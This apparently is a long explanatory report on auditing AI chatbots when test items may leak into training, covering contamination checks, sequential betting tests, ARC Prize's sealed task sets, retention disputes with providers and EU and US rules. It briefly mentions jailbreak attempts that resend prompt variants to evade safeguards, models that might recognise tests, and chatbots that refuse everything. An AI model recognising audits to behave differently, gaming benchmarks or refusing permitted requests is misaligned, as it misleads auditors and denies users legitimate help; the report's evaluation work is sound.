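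Other parts of the method work well for chatbot audits. Hannák and colleagues ran identical searches from all accounts at the same moment and gave each experiment a duplicate control account, identical to one of the others, so that any difference between the two had to be noise. In the part of the study with real users, they counted a difference as personalisation only if it exceeded the difference between two control accounts. By this measure, 11.7% of Google results were personalised. A chatbot auditor can use similar controls by mixing exposed and fresh items in random order within the same hours, and by sending some items twice on the same day to measure noise.

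### Writing fresh items afterwards

An auditor who sent every item in the first wave has no sealed items left for the second. They can write new ones, but because the old and new items were not split at random, they may differ systematically in difficulty.

Writing new problems that closely match an existing test can take a lot of work. GSM8k is a public collection of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, suspected that models had trained on it and commissioned a parallel set, GSM1k. The writers saw three GSM8k problems of a given difficulty, measured by the number of solution steps, and wrote new ones to match, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed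 every check, and the researchers discarded 170 of those to keep the answers about as large as those in GSM8k.

Three checks tested whether the new problems matched those in GSM8k. People asked to pick out the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new set may have been slightly easier. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, which predates GSM8k's release, scored about the same on both sets.

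Frozen older models are particularly useful for checking whether the old and new test sets are equally difficult. Auditors can run an open-weight model on their own computer without exposing either set. If the model fails 20% of the old items and 26% of the new ones, the sets don't match in difficulty. Similar failure rates can't prove that the sets match for the chatbot, which may have different weaknesses.

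The most affected models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. Zhang and colleagues thought the strongest models had probably learned to solve such problems in general, whether or not they had seen GSM8k. Exposure to a test item may therefore produce no gap if the model would have answered it correctly anyway. The gaps also reflect three years of GSM8k copies circulating online, so they don't measure the effect of a tester's queries.

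Testing commercial models meant sending GSM1k to their providers. The researchers believed that providers don't usually train on such data, but they held back a small number of finished problems as a sealed set in case the rest leaked that way. A sealed set of a few dozen problems would reveal only a very large leak, so auditors should choose its size based on the smallest gap they want to detect between scores on sealed and submitted problems.

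### Checking after every batch

Fresh items are expensive to write, so an auditor will want to stop testing as soon as the answer is clear. But an auditor who runs an ordinary significance test after each batch of items, and stops at the first significant result, will get far too many false positives.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this with the same kind of wager that Richter and colleagues later used for language models. They compare a model's decisions about two groups of people, but an auditor can put fresh items in one group and exposed items in the other. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and, for each pair of items, multiplies it by

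1 + λ × (fresh result − exposed result)

where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, and the stake λ depends only on earlier pairs. As in the earlier test, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% if the threshold is 20.

With λ fixed at 0.5, the wealth grows by 50% when only the fresh item fails, falls by 50% when only the exposed item fails, and otherwise doesn't change. If fresh items fail 18% of the time and exposed items 6%, the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 90 pairs on average. The auditor could then keep the other 110 fresh items sealed for a later wave. In practice, λ starts at zero and is adjusted as results come in, so the test takes longer. Stopping early tends to exaggerate the gap, because the auditor stops when the gap happens to look large. An auditor who needs to measure the gap, not just show that it exists, should finish the set.

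A simpler correction is to halve the allowed false-alarm rate for each new batch, from 2.5% to 1.25% and so on. By the tenth batch, only a result with a probability below 0.005% would count as evidence of unfairness. On data about loans, incomes and health insurance, Chugg and colleagues found that this correction usually detected unfairness later than betting did. Without any correction, testing was occasionally faster than betting, but only with a very high false-alarm rate.

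Their guarantee still holds when the model retrains. At each step, the test compares the two groups' average results under the current model, given everything that has happened so far, so the model can change between steps, even in response to the auditor's earlier queries. In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting method stayed within its guaranteed false-alarm rate, while the halving method exceeded it in a nontrivial share of runs.

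This makes the test valid for the model that users currently have. It doesn't show how the model would have behaved without the audit. Measuring that still requires both exposed and fresh items. The test could also miss a gap that opened after one update and closed after the next, because its power is guaranteed only if the gap persists.

Auditors who look at several topics have to combine the evidence. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, compare ways to do this when each topic has its own wealth. The standard method compares the highest wealth with a threshold that rises in proportion to the number of topics, from 20 for one topic to 200 for ten. The alternatives keep the threshold at 20 and apply it to the average or the product of all the wealths.

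| Wealth in ten topics | Highest (alarm at 200) | Average (alarm at 20) | Product (alarm at 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 in every topic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 57.7, alarm |
| 250 in one topic, 0.5 in the other nine | 250, alarm | 25.5, alarm | 0.5 |

Multiplying works well when exposure has a small effect on every topic, but badly when it has a large effect on only one. Bharti and colleagues construct a balanced test and prove that it stops quickly in both cases. An auditor who doesn't know how widely the effects of training on test items spread would do best with such a test. The auditor has to choose the rule before seeing any results, because picking whichever one raises an alarm would undo the guaranteed limit on false alarms.

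### A theory of audits under model updates

These methods detect a change after it has happened. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask whether an auditor can predict which updates would leave a model's fairness unchanged. They focus on statistical parity, the difference between the rates at which a model approves two groups.

In one set-up, the owner gives the auditor a random sample of inputs with the current model's decisions. The auditor doesn't know what kind of model made the decisions, but the owner discloses the class of models it may switch to, for example all random forests of a certain size. The auditor then estimates the current gap between the groups and looks for models in that class with the same gap. Finding one such model is "weak" auditing, and finding all of them is "strong" auditing.

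Their main result is that weak auditing is possible exactly when a number called the SP dimension is finite. It measures how many different ways the class has of treating the two groups, and it is never larger than the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. To estimate the gap to within ε, the auditor needs a sample that grows at least in proportion to

SP dimension / ε²

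The auditor must therefore check more when the owner keeps more freedom. For a class with an SP dimension of one million and an ε of 0.02, the expression is 2.5 billion, ignoring constant factors. The experiments were much smaller, replacing a logistic regression with a small neural network or a random forest on two datasets, one about criminal defendants and the other about students.

The theory doesn't cover updates that the audit itself causes. It fixes the owner's class of possible models in advance and doesn't let the new model depend on which inputs the auditor used. Ajarra and Basu leave language models and interactive audits, in which each side responds to the other, to future work. A provider that retrains on chats also couldn't easily describe the class of models it might release next, except to say that the architecture will stay the same. The class of all models with that architecture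 would be far too flexible for the result to help in practice.

### A protocol for repeated audits

An auditor planning several waves could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the claim before writing any items: which requests it covers, what counts as a failure, and the smallest change worth detecting. Calculate the size of each set from that change.

2. Write the items for all planned waves at once. Four waves with 200 exposed items and 200 fresh ones in each later wave need 800 items, plus some spares. Group near-copies under one template. Include harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones, and score them separately, to catch a chatbot that has started refusing everything.

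3. Run the whole pool through an open-weight model on a computer that nobody else can read. Sort templates into groups of similar difficulty, then assign them at random within each group to the exposed set or to a sealed set for a particular wave. If there are enough items, hold back some from each exposed template to measure spillover.

4. Fix the scoring rules, the comparisons and the rule for stopping early. Publish a hash of the plan and the assignment. This reveals nothing about the items but lets others check later that the auditor didn't change either one.

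5. Keep sealed items away from every commercial model, including any that might help to write, translate or score them. A grading program that calls the provider's own API would expose an item as surely as the test does.

6. Send the exposed set in the first wave. For each request, record the time, the account and its data settings, the access route, the model's name, the temperature, any instructions, and the full text in both directions. Save dated copies of the provider's data rules. Don't rate answers or send corrections.

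7. In the second wave, send exposed and fresh items in random order from the same clean accounts. If the product updates within hours, keep the wave short enough to fall between updates, or at least spread both sets evenly over it. Send a random tenth of the items twice to measure noise. If the provider still offers the old checkpoint, run both sets on it the same day. Have people or programs score the answers without knowing which set an item came from.

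8. Report the failure rate on fresh items as the main result, with its interval. Beside it, give the exposure gap, the change since the first wave and the number of items behind each figure. Report any comparison between used and sealed templates, and every occasion on which someone looked at the results. If an interval includes zero, call the change undetermined, and give the largest rise and fall that the data allow.

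9. Move the opened set out of the sealed pool, whatever the result. It can serve in the next wave as a set that the provider has received once, next to the original items that it has received twice. Comparing the two would show whether repeated sending adds to the effect. It can't serve as fresh again, and if the sealed sets run out, the auditor has to write new items and check their difficulty before the next wave.

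## Keeping test items out of training

A sealed item is safe from training until the auditor sends it. After that, whether it stays out of training depends on the access route, that route's terms, and whether the provider follows them. Auditors can use seven main safeguards, alone or together.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What the auditor must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out in a consumer account | Ordinary training on the auditor's chats | The provider applies the setting, and no exception covers the chats | Almost nothing |
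| Using the API | Training by default, under typical business terms | The provider's terms and the account owner's settings | Usage fees, and a system without the app's instructions or memory |
| Zero data retention | Any later use of the stored text | The provider really deletes everything | A special agreement, which may not cover every model |
| A fixed checkpoint in an isolated environment | Any contact between the items and the provider | The checkpoint is the one that users get | Hardware, and the provider's help unless the weights are public |
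| A marker string asking for exclusion | Training by developers who filter for the string | The developer looks for it | Almost nothing, but it labels the text as a test |
| Single-use items | Retesting on items the model has already seen | Old items don't teach the model to handle new ones | A new set for every wave |
| Regularly replaced tests | Exposure that builds up over years | The new version isn't too similar to the old one | Heavy writing costs, and a break in the series of scores |

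Opting out of training protects test items only weakly, because the provider still stores the chats and may still train on flagged or rated ones. But it lets the auditor keep testing the product that consumers use, rather than the API or an isolated copy.

Zero data retention is a stronger safeguard, but the auditor can't observe the deletion, and the term may cover less than it seems to. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) advises customers to ask whether it covers logs, metadata and safety signals as well as prompts and answers.

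Auditors who test a model in an isolated environment don't have to trust anyone to delete the test items. With an open-weight model, the auditor can download the weights and run them on their own computer. With a closed model, the provider would have to install a copy on hardware from which it can't collect logs, and the auditor would have to trust that this copy matches the deployed checkpoint. In either case, testing the weights alone leaves out the product's filters, memory and standing instructions.

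Marker strings were designed for web pages. A publisher puts a long random code in every file of a test and asks developers to discard any text containing it. The code protects a chat prompt only if the provider also searches its chat logs for the code. A privacy filter might delete the code and keep the test item. The code could also help a model recognise tests.

An auditor who uses each item only once doesn't have to rely on any promise from the provider. Sending one item 20 times in a few minutes still counts as a single use, as long as the system can't update between sends. The main drawback is that this takes many items. An auditor who sends 200 every quarter would need 1,600 for two years of testing.

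### How ARC Prize protects its tests

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, combines several of these safeguards in ARC-AGI, a series of tests of how well AI systems solve unfamiliar puzzles. In the first two versions, a model is given pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In the third, the model plays simple games without instructions.

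ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* divides the tasks into three sets. Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize sends the semi-private tasks to commercial models through their APIs to produce the official scores. Only a few trusted parties can access the private tasks, which ARC Prize uses to rank entries in its competition. In ARC-AGI-2, the semi-private and private sets have 120 tasks each (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

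ARC Prize requires a zero data retention agreement from every provider it tests. It also turns off web search, because a model could send part of a hidden task to a search engine. Even so, it acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time, which is why it calls the set semi-private.

ARC Prize uses the same tasks many times. Its *Results* lists ARC-AGI-2 scores for 38 models or model families, from 14 developers, dated between 9 June and 20 November 2026. Each score required sending the tasks at least once, and ARC Prize often repeats a test with the model set to reason for longer or shorter. If each developer had a 1% chance of accidentally keeping the tasks, there would be about a 13% chance that at least one had kept them. Such a leak would mainly affect that developer's own later models, unless the tasks spread further.

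ARC Prize limits this build-up by releasing a new version of its benchmark about once a year. It announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Making new versions is expensive. ARC Prize built a game studio to make the third, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. For the second, it had people try every task and kept only those that at least two people solved.

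Writing new tasks also doesn't stop developers from training models on similar ones once the format is public. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026; the previous record was 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic, unlike the makers of earlier models, developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private test made of similar games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that this didn't rule out a broader gain in reasoning. Neither test can show whether training on similar puzzles explains the score, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what Opus 5 trained on.

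### The gap between public and semi-private scores

ARC Prize also looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a model may score higher on those. If the semi-private tasks leak too, the gap narrows.

A gap can also narrow because a model has become much better at both sets. These invented scores show the difference:

| | Public score | Semi-private score | Gap | Ratio of odds |
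|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| Later model, after a leak | 62% | 61% | 1 point | 1.04 |
| Much better model, no leak | 98% | 97% | 1 point | 1.5 |

The odds are the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it. They are 1.5 at 60% and 1 at 50%, so the ratio of the odds is 1.5. The much better model has the same ratio, so the semi-private tasks are still harder by the same factor, and the gap shrank only because both scores were close to 100%. After a leak, the ratio falls. Auditors should compare the odds as well as the gap, although near 100% a single task can change the ratio a lot. The top models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the gap on that version is no longer very informative.

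Scores can also rise because a model has trained on similar tasks. Chollet and colleagues think this is happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to the colours ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. It had evidently trained on plenty of ARC material, but all of it could have been public. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers had deliberately trained models on similar tasks or how much this training had raised scores.

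Chance can change the gap too. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes results for each public task, so the gap can be worked out for two settings of one model:

| Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 | Public tasks solved | Semi-private score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum reasoning | 114 of 120 (95.0%) | 90.4% | 4.6 points |
| High reasoning | 109 of 120 (90.8%) | 88.3% | 2.5 points |

These counts exclude credit for partly solved tasks. Both settings use the same trained model, yet the gaps differ by about two points. For two random sets of 120 tasks at these scores, the gap has a margin of error of about ±6.6 points, so a change of a few points between models is weak evidence of a leak. For outside submissions, ARC Prize accepts a new ARC-AGI-2 score only if the gap is within three points, a rule Opus 5 would pass at one setting and fail at the other.

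The normal gap between public and semi-private scores also depends on the benchmark version. ARC Prize allows a gap of ten points for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier. For ARC-AGI-3 it allows 15 points and expects semi-private scores to be higher, because the public games are harder. A semi-private leak would therefore widen the gap on ARC-AGI-3, rather than narrow it as on ARC-AGI-1.

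Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. The model may have been trained on the public games. But there are only 25 of them, so if each counts equally, one game is worth four percentage points. Luck on one or two games could account for the difference.

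Comparing scores on the semi-private and private tasks would be more direct, provided the two sets are equally hard. If a model did much better on the semi-private tasks, a leak would be the most likely cause. ARC Prize could run this check on an open-weight model using its own computers, but testing a commercial model through an API would expose the private tasks.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

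ARC Prize's own rules prevented it from testing Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The model was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, dated 9 June, the company would keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days on every platform, and no customer could use either model with zero data retention.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because it didn't want its hidden tasks retained. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators withheld their proprietary prompts.

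Anthropic wanted the data to detect misuse. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Staff can read it only through a controlled process, for example after a flag. Anthropic later denied introducing the rule to train on business customers' data, which it said it never does without explicit permission.

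If Anthropic kept to this, ARC's puzzles probably had little chance of reaching training. Coloured grids are also unlikely to trigger a filter for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But ARC Prize would have had to rely on Anthropic's internal controls for 30 days, and making one exception would have made it harder to insist on zero retention from other providers.

An auditor with 200 forbidden requests would face a greater risk, because Anthropic's systems would probably flag many of them. Sending each prompt 20 times with small changes would also closely resemble the attack Anthropic describes.

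Besides retention, Fable 5's withdrawal was an obstacle to testing it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model three days after its release because of a jailbreak. In July, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* still described Fable as awaiting a test on ARC-AGI-3.

Anthropic relaxed the retention rule at the start of September, when it launched Fable 5.1. It let eligible customers use the model with zero data retention until a replacement system was ready. That system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, holds monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 business customers, many of whom, especially in regulated industries, had found it hard to use models that required retention. OpenAI had described similar technology in August, the day before an Anthropic employee confirmed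 his company's plan, according to The Stack.

ARC Prize eventually tested Fable 5 and reported scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The results are dated 9 June, the model's release date, but ARC Prize doesn't state when it ran the tests or on what terms. Its policy requires zero data retention from every provider, so Anthropic had probably agreed to that before the tests, either as an exception or under the September change.

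ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5 or 5.1. The same column is blank for several other companies' models, so the missing scores don't show that the dispute continued. The Decoder cites ARC Prize for a score of about 20% for "Fable-class" models, but the results page has no such score. The first Fable model with a listed ARC-AGI-3 score is Fable 5.2, which reached 97.72% in November.

### When the protected route serves a different system

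Even with zero data retention, API test results may not apply to the product that consumers use. Fable 5's filters, for example, checked each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology before it reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered any flagged prompt. Through the API, the same prompt got a refusal unless the tester had enabled the fallback to Opus 4.8.

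Whether a tester uses the fallback or counts refusals as failures could change a score substantially. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions with the fallback on, and at 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures.

The difference could hide real failures from a safety audit. If an auditor sent 200 forbidden requests through the API and the filters flagged them all, the auditor would record 200 refusals. The app would send the same requests to Opus 4.8, which might comply with some. Even an auditor who tested the company's coding tool, Claude Code, could miss the switch to Opus 4.8, because the tool recorded it in a separate log and not in the answer.

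API settings can matter as much as filters. ARC Prize's original set-up for ARC-AGI-3 discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of keeping the reasoning and summarising older parts of a long session. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard approach without provider-specific settings so that the comparison is fair. It has since adopted two set-ups, one neutral and one that uses the provider's own features, and labels each result with the set-up used.

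The right set-up depends on the claim. A comparison between models needs the same set-up for each. A claim about a product needs the settings that the product uses, which an outsider may not know.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could ease part of this conflict, because Anthropic's automated monitoring would still run while the data stayed in the auditor's own storage. But it is for business customers, so it wouldn't protect test items typed into a consumer app.

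### Splitting the test between two routes

An auditor who needs both protection and realism can divide the test items. Most stay private until the auditor sends them through a protected route, such as an API with zero data retention. The auditor sends a small disposable set through the consumer app and assumes the provider will train on it.

The auditor also sends the disposable items through the protected route on the same day, to see how differently the two routes treat the same requests. This gives an estimate for the app:

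failure rate in the app ≈ sealed items' rate on the API + (disposable items' rate in the app − disposable items' rate on the API)

Suppose the chatbot fails 18% of 400 sealed items on the API, and the auditor has 100 disposable items. Here are two possible outcomes, with approximate 95% margins:

| | Routes often disagree | Routes rarely disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable items failed on both routes | 10 | 18 |
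| Failed only on the API | 10 | 2 |
| Failed only in the app | 2 | 0 |
| Estimate for the app from the formula | 10%, give or take 7.6 points | 16%, give or take 4.7 points |
| Estimate from the disposable items alone | 12%, give or take 6.4 points | 18%, give or take 7.5 points |

The sealed items make the estimate for the app considerably more precise if the two routes rarely disagree. If they often disagree, the sealed items add nothing useful, and the auditor should report the routes separately. The auditor then has to base any claim about the app on the disposable items, and may need more of them.

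The auditor should choose the disposable items at random from the same pool as the sealed ones, so the comparison between routes applies to both. The auditor should again assign whole templates to one set or the other to limit spillover. The API and the app may well share a checkpoint, in which case anything the model learned from the app would also affect later tests on the API.

Opting out of training in the consumer account is free and adds some protection. But an auditor who wants to measure the exposure effect should leave training on and resend the disposable items in the next wave, alongside new ones.

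Some models have no protected route, and Fable 5 had none in June. The auditor can then refuse to test, as ARC Prize did, or write items solely for that test and treat them all as exposed afterwards.

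## How long a test result counts, and what should trigger a new test

An auditor with a limited supply of sealed items has to decide when to open the next set. Waiting too long means relying on an outdated result, but testing too often uses up the items. Regulators have the same problem when they decide how long a certificate should last.

### Fixed dates, announced changes and measured changes

The simplest rule is to retest on a fixed schedule, such as once a year. Another is to retest whenever the provider announces a change. An auditor can also monitor the system and retest only when the measurements change by more than a set amount.

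How well each rule works depends on how often the system changes. The table compares a chatbot that gets a new checkpoint every four months with a coding model that gets one every five hours, the fastest rate Cursor reports for Composer. The table assumes 200 fresh items per test.

| Rule | Chatbot, updated every four months | Coding model, updated every five hours |
|---|---|---|
| Test once a year | The result describes the current checkpoint for at most four months | The result describes the current checkpoint for at most five hours |
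| Test after every announced release | 3 tests and 600 fresh items a year | Up to 1,752 tests and about 350,000 fresh items a year |
| Test after a measured change | Can catch unannounced changes too | Practical only if the alarm ignores very small changes |

A result from an older checkpoint may still be roughly right, but nobody knows without checking. One advantage of testing on fixed dates is that a provider can't avoid a test by keeping quiet about an update, but it can prepare for a date it knows in advance.

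Testing after each release works for the chatbot but is impossible for the coding model. Even with enough test items, the auditor could hardly finish scoring one checkpoint before the next replaced it.

Measurement is more promising for the coding model, but a detector that reacts to any change in the weights would raise an alarm after almost every update. The auditor has to measure the model's behaviour and compare it with that of the version that passed the original test, not the previous checkpoint. If each update raised the failure rate by 0.01 percentage points, no single increase would be noticeable, but 1,752 updates in a year would add about 17.5 points.

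Whichever rule the auditor follows, the retest needs fresh items.

### The same audit over 13 months

Facchini's venture-investment study, a single-author preprint from November 2026, shows how much audit results can change in a year. Each model decided whether to invest in a startup pitch and how much, and the founders differed only in name, pronouns and university. The 36 names were chosen to suggest the founder's gender and one of six origins. The universities were split evenly between elite ones, such as Harvard, and less prestigious ones, such as the University of Utah. Each model judged the 216 resulting profiles 25 times each, which took 5,400 calls per pitch.

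Facchini tested four models on 14 September 2025 and six on 14 September 2026, using the same pitch for a language-learning tool. On 18 and 19 October 2026, six models judged that pitch and five new pitches. The three waves took 248,400 API calls.

The preference for elite universities persisted. In all 16 runs with the original pitch, founders from elite universities received more money on average. In October, the effect was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

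The size of the effect was less stable. For GPT-4.1, the one original model still available under its old identifier, the average advantage for elite founders fell from about €17,000 to €13,000 in a year. In 2025 the model also favoured founders with French names over those with white American names, but that difference had disappeared by 2026. Facchini sent the same prompts both times, so a change in wording can't explain these changes.

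The evidence that the overall pattern changed is stronger than the evidence for any single change. The fall in the elite advantage is statistically significant if every call counts as an independent observation, but it could be chance under the stricter test, which compares the 36 names. Under that test, Facchini found a significant change only when testing all nine measured effects together (p = 0.005). GPT-4.1's results barely moved between September and October 2026, so ordinary variation is a less likely explanation for the change over the year.

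Claude Fable 5.1 changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1 had in a year. The advantage it gave elite founders rose from about €37,000 to €71,000, although its model identifier stayed the same. Facchini repeated the run only once, so the rise could reflect either a change on Anthropic's side or unusually large variation between runs.

DeepSeek's newer model also showed the preference in a different form. Among funded founders, those from elite universities received about €9,000 more than the others, compared with €30,000 more under the older model. But the gap in the share of founders funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points.

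Facchini settled on the hypotheses about change after collecting the first two waves, so these results are a weaker test of them than a study planned in advance would be. The 2025 records also omit the model name the provider returned with each answer.

The study shows that test results went out of date, but not that the models learned from the audit. Facchini didn't hold back a random set of founder profiles to compare with the ones already sent. The five pitches introduced in October can't serve as that comparison, because they describe different businesses and ran in a fixed order. Facchini also used paid API accounts, whose inputs providers usually don't train on by default, so the earlier waves probably had little effect on the later ones.

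### Notice periods from zero to six months

Retesting after announced changes works only if providers announce them in time. Facchini examined 43 passages from the documents and contracts of five developers and Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models in the study.

| Company | Stated notice before retiring a generally available model | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1 |
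| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1 was still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1 left the shared service in May 2026 |
| Google | None | 3.5 months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same or that the company would announce changes. The notice periods appeared in documentation, which companies can edit at any time. Facchini classified the passages alone, with help from a language model, and didn't see the contracts that large customers negotiate privately.

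Most of these periods apply only when a company retires a model. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's outputs, but the documents give no dates for these changes. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It recorded this in a changelog, but Facchini reports that nothing in the responses indicated the switch.

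Even six months' notice wouldn't tell an auditor whether the replacement model had trained on their test items.

### How assessors see changing systems

In *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 experts about assessing AI systems that change. They were 14 technical specialists from industry, four assessors and eight academic researchers, most of them in Europe. The interviews ran from August to November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

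The interviewees said assessors often can't tell in advance whether retraining will improve or damage a system. After a change, assessors often have to retest the whole system because new data can affect parts that nobody meant to alter. Many organisations avoided retraining for this reason.

Brecker and colleagues recommend setting the validity period of an AI assessment separately for each system, based on how fast the system's inputs and surroundings change and how much harm a change could do. They conclude that AI assessments shouldn't have a standard period, and contrast this with certificates under the EU's data protection law, which last three years if the system doesn't change substantially.

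A test result can become outdated even if nobody updates the system. The grocery delivery company Instacart used a model to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. In March 2020, its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% because the pandemic had changed how people shopped. A rule that required retesting only after a software update would not have triggered a new test.

The same could happen to the 200 forbidden requests. If users start asking for a new kind of dangerous help, the old requests no longer represent what people send, even if the chatbot answers them exactly as before. The auditor then needs to draw new test requests from what users currently send.

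Interviewees also complained that some monitoring tools were so expensive that they made an AI system uneconomic. Some organisations preferred to tolerate declining performance. Brecker and colleagues think tolerating a decline is acceptable for a machine that sorts tomatoes by colour, but not for systems that make decisions about loans or jobs.

The interviews show how practitioners view these problems, but not how common the problems are. None of the eight problems that Brecker and colleagues identify involves an assessor's own inputs entering training. However, they describe a practice that could prevent this, in which an organisation collects new data and checks it in bulk before training on it. They criticise the practice because it delays learning, but it would also give a provider a chance to remove test items.

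### What the laws require

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a requirement that hiring tools be audited for bias on a fixed yearly schedule. The rules don't address whether test inputs can end up in a tool's training data. That risk may be smaller in these audits because they normally use records of the tool's past decisions, so auditors don't have to send it new inputs. They use test data only when there are too few records.

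Under the EU's AI Act, it is mainly changes to a system that trigger a new assessment. The Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and general-purpose chatbots are usually not in this category. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets those requirements. A system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment.

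Article 43 makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the original assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes learning as a system automatically adapting how it carries out its functions.

A provider can specify its data sources, training method and safety checks in advance, but it can't predict the exact weights that training will produce. The Act is unclear on whether specifying the procedure is enough. If it is, a provider could train on an assessor's test items without triggering a new assessment, as long as training on user inputs was part of the original plan.

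The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs (European Commission, *Article 15*).

A fixed list of audit prompts doesn't fit this description well, because the model's outputs don't influence the list. The rule comes closer to covering the problem if the provider trains on the model's biased answers to those prompts. Even then, the rule is meant to stop bias from reinforcing itself, and a provider could do that while still making a repeated test invalid.

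Article 15 also requires protection against data poisoning, meaning attempts to manipulate the training data. A filter designed to stop poisoning might remove an auditor's prompts, even though an ordinary audit isn't meant to manipulate the data.

A provider must continue to monitor a high-risk system after it goes on sale. According to the AI Act Explorer's passage on monitoring, this is key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. But Facchini points out that a company that builds a high-risk system on another developer's model must monitor the system throughout its life, even though the Act sets no notice period for changes to the underlying model.

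The main high-risk requirements, including Article 15, don't apply yet. The European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The law also requires the European Commission to publish guidance on monitoring, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The template could include a question about how providers keep outside test inputs out of training, but the law doesn't require one.

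US law has a more detailed version of advance approval for medical devices. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a *predetermined change control plan* for a device. For AI devices, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the changes it plans to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

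In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles that call for keeping training and test data independent. This principle addresses contamination of the manufacturer's own test set, but it doesn't specifically cover queries an outside auditor sends to a device already in use. A change control plan would be a natural place for the manufacturer to promise not to train on those queries.

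### Version labels, update logs, drift limits and continuous access

Facchini recommends labeling every answer with the model version that produced it. An auditor could then see whether an update happened partway through a wave. But Fable 5.1's results changed while the model name in its responses stayed the same, so the label would need to cover filters, standing instructions and serving software as well as the weights.

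A public update log would show what changed and when. To help with exposure effects, it would also need to list the date of the newest user data used to train each checkpoint, and the auditor would have to trust that the log is accurate. Suppose an auditor sends the first wave of prompts in early March, and the provider releases a new checkpoint in June. If the log lists 28 February as the latest date for user data, the auditor's prompts can't have influenced the new weights. If it lists 30 April, the auditor should treat the prompts as exposed.

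A limit on drift would suit products that change too often for a full test after each update. A regulator might let the provider keep releasing checkpoints as long as the chatbot's failure rate stays within 5 percentage points of the 20% measured in the original test. The auditor would have to measure the current rate with fresh test items.

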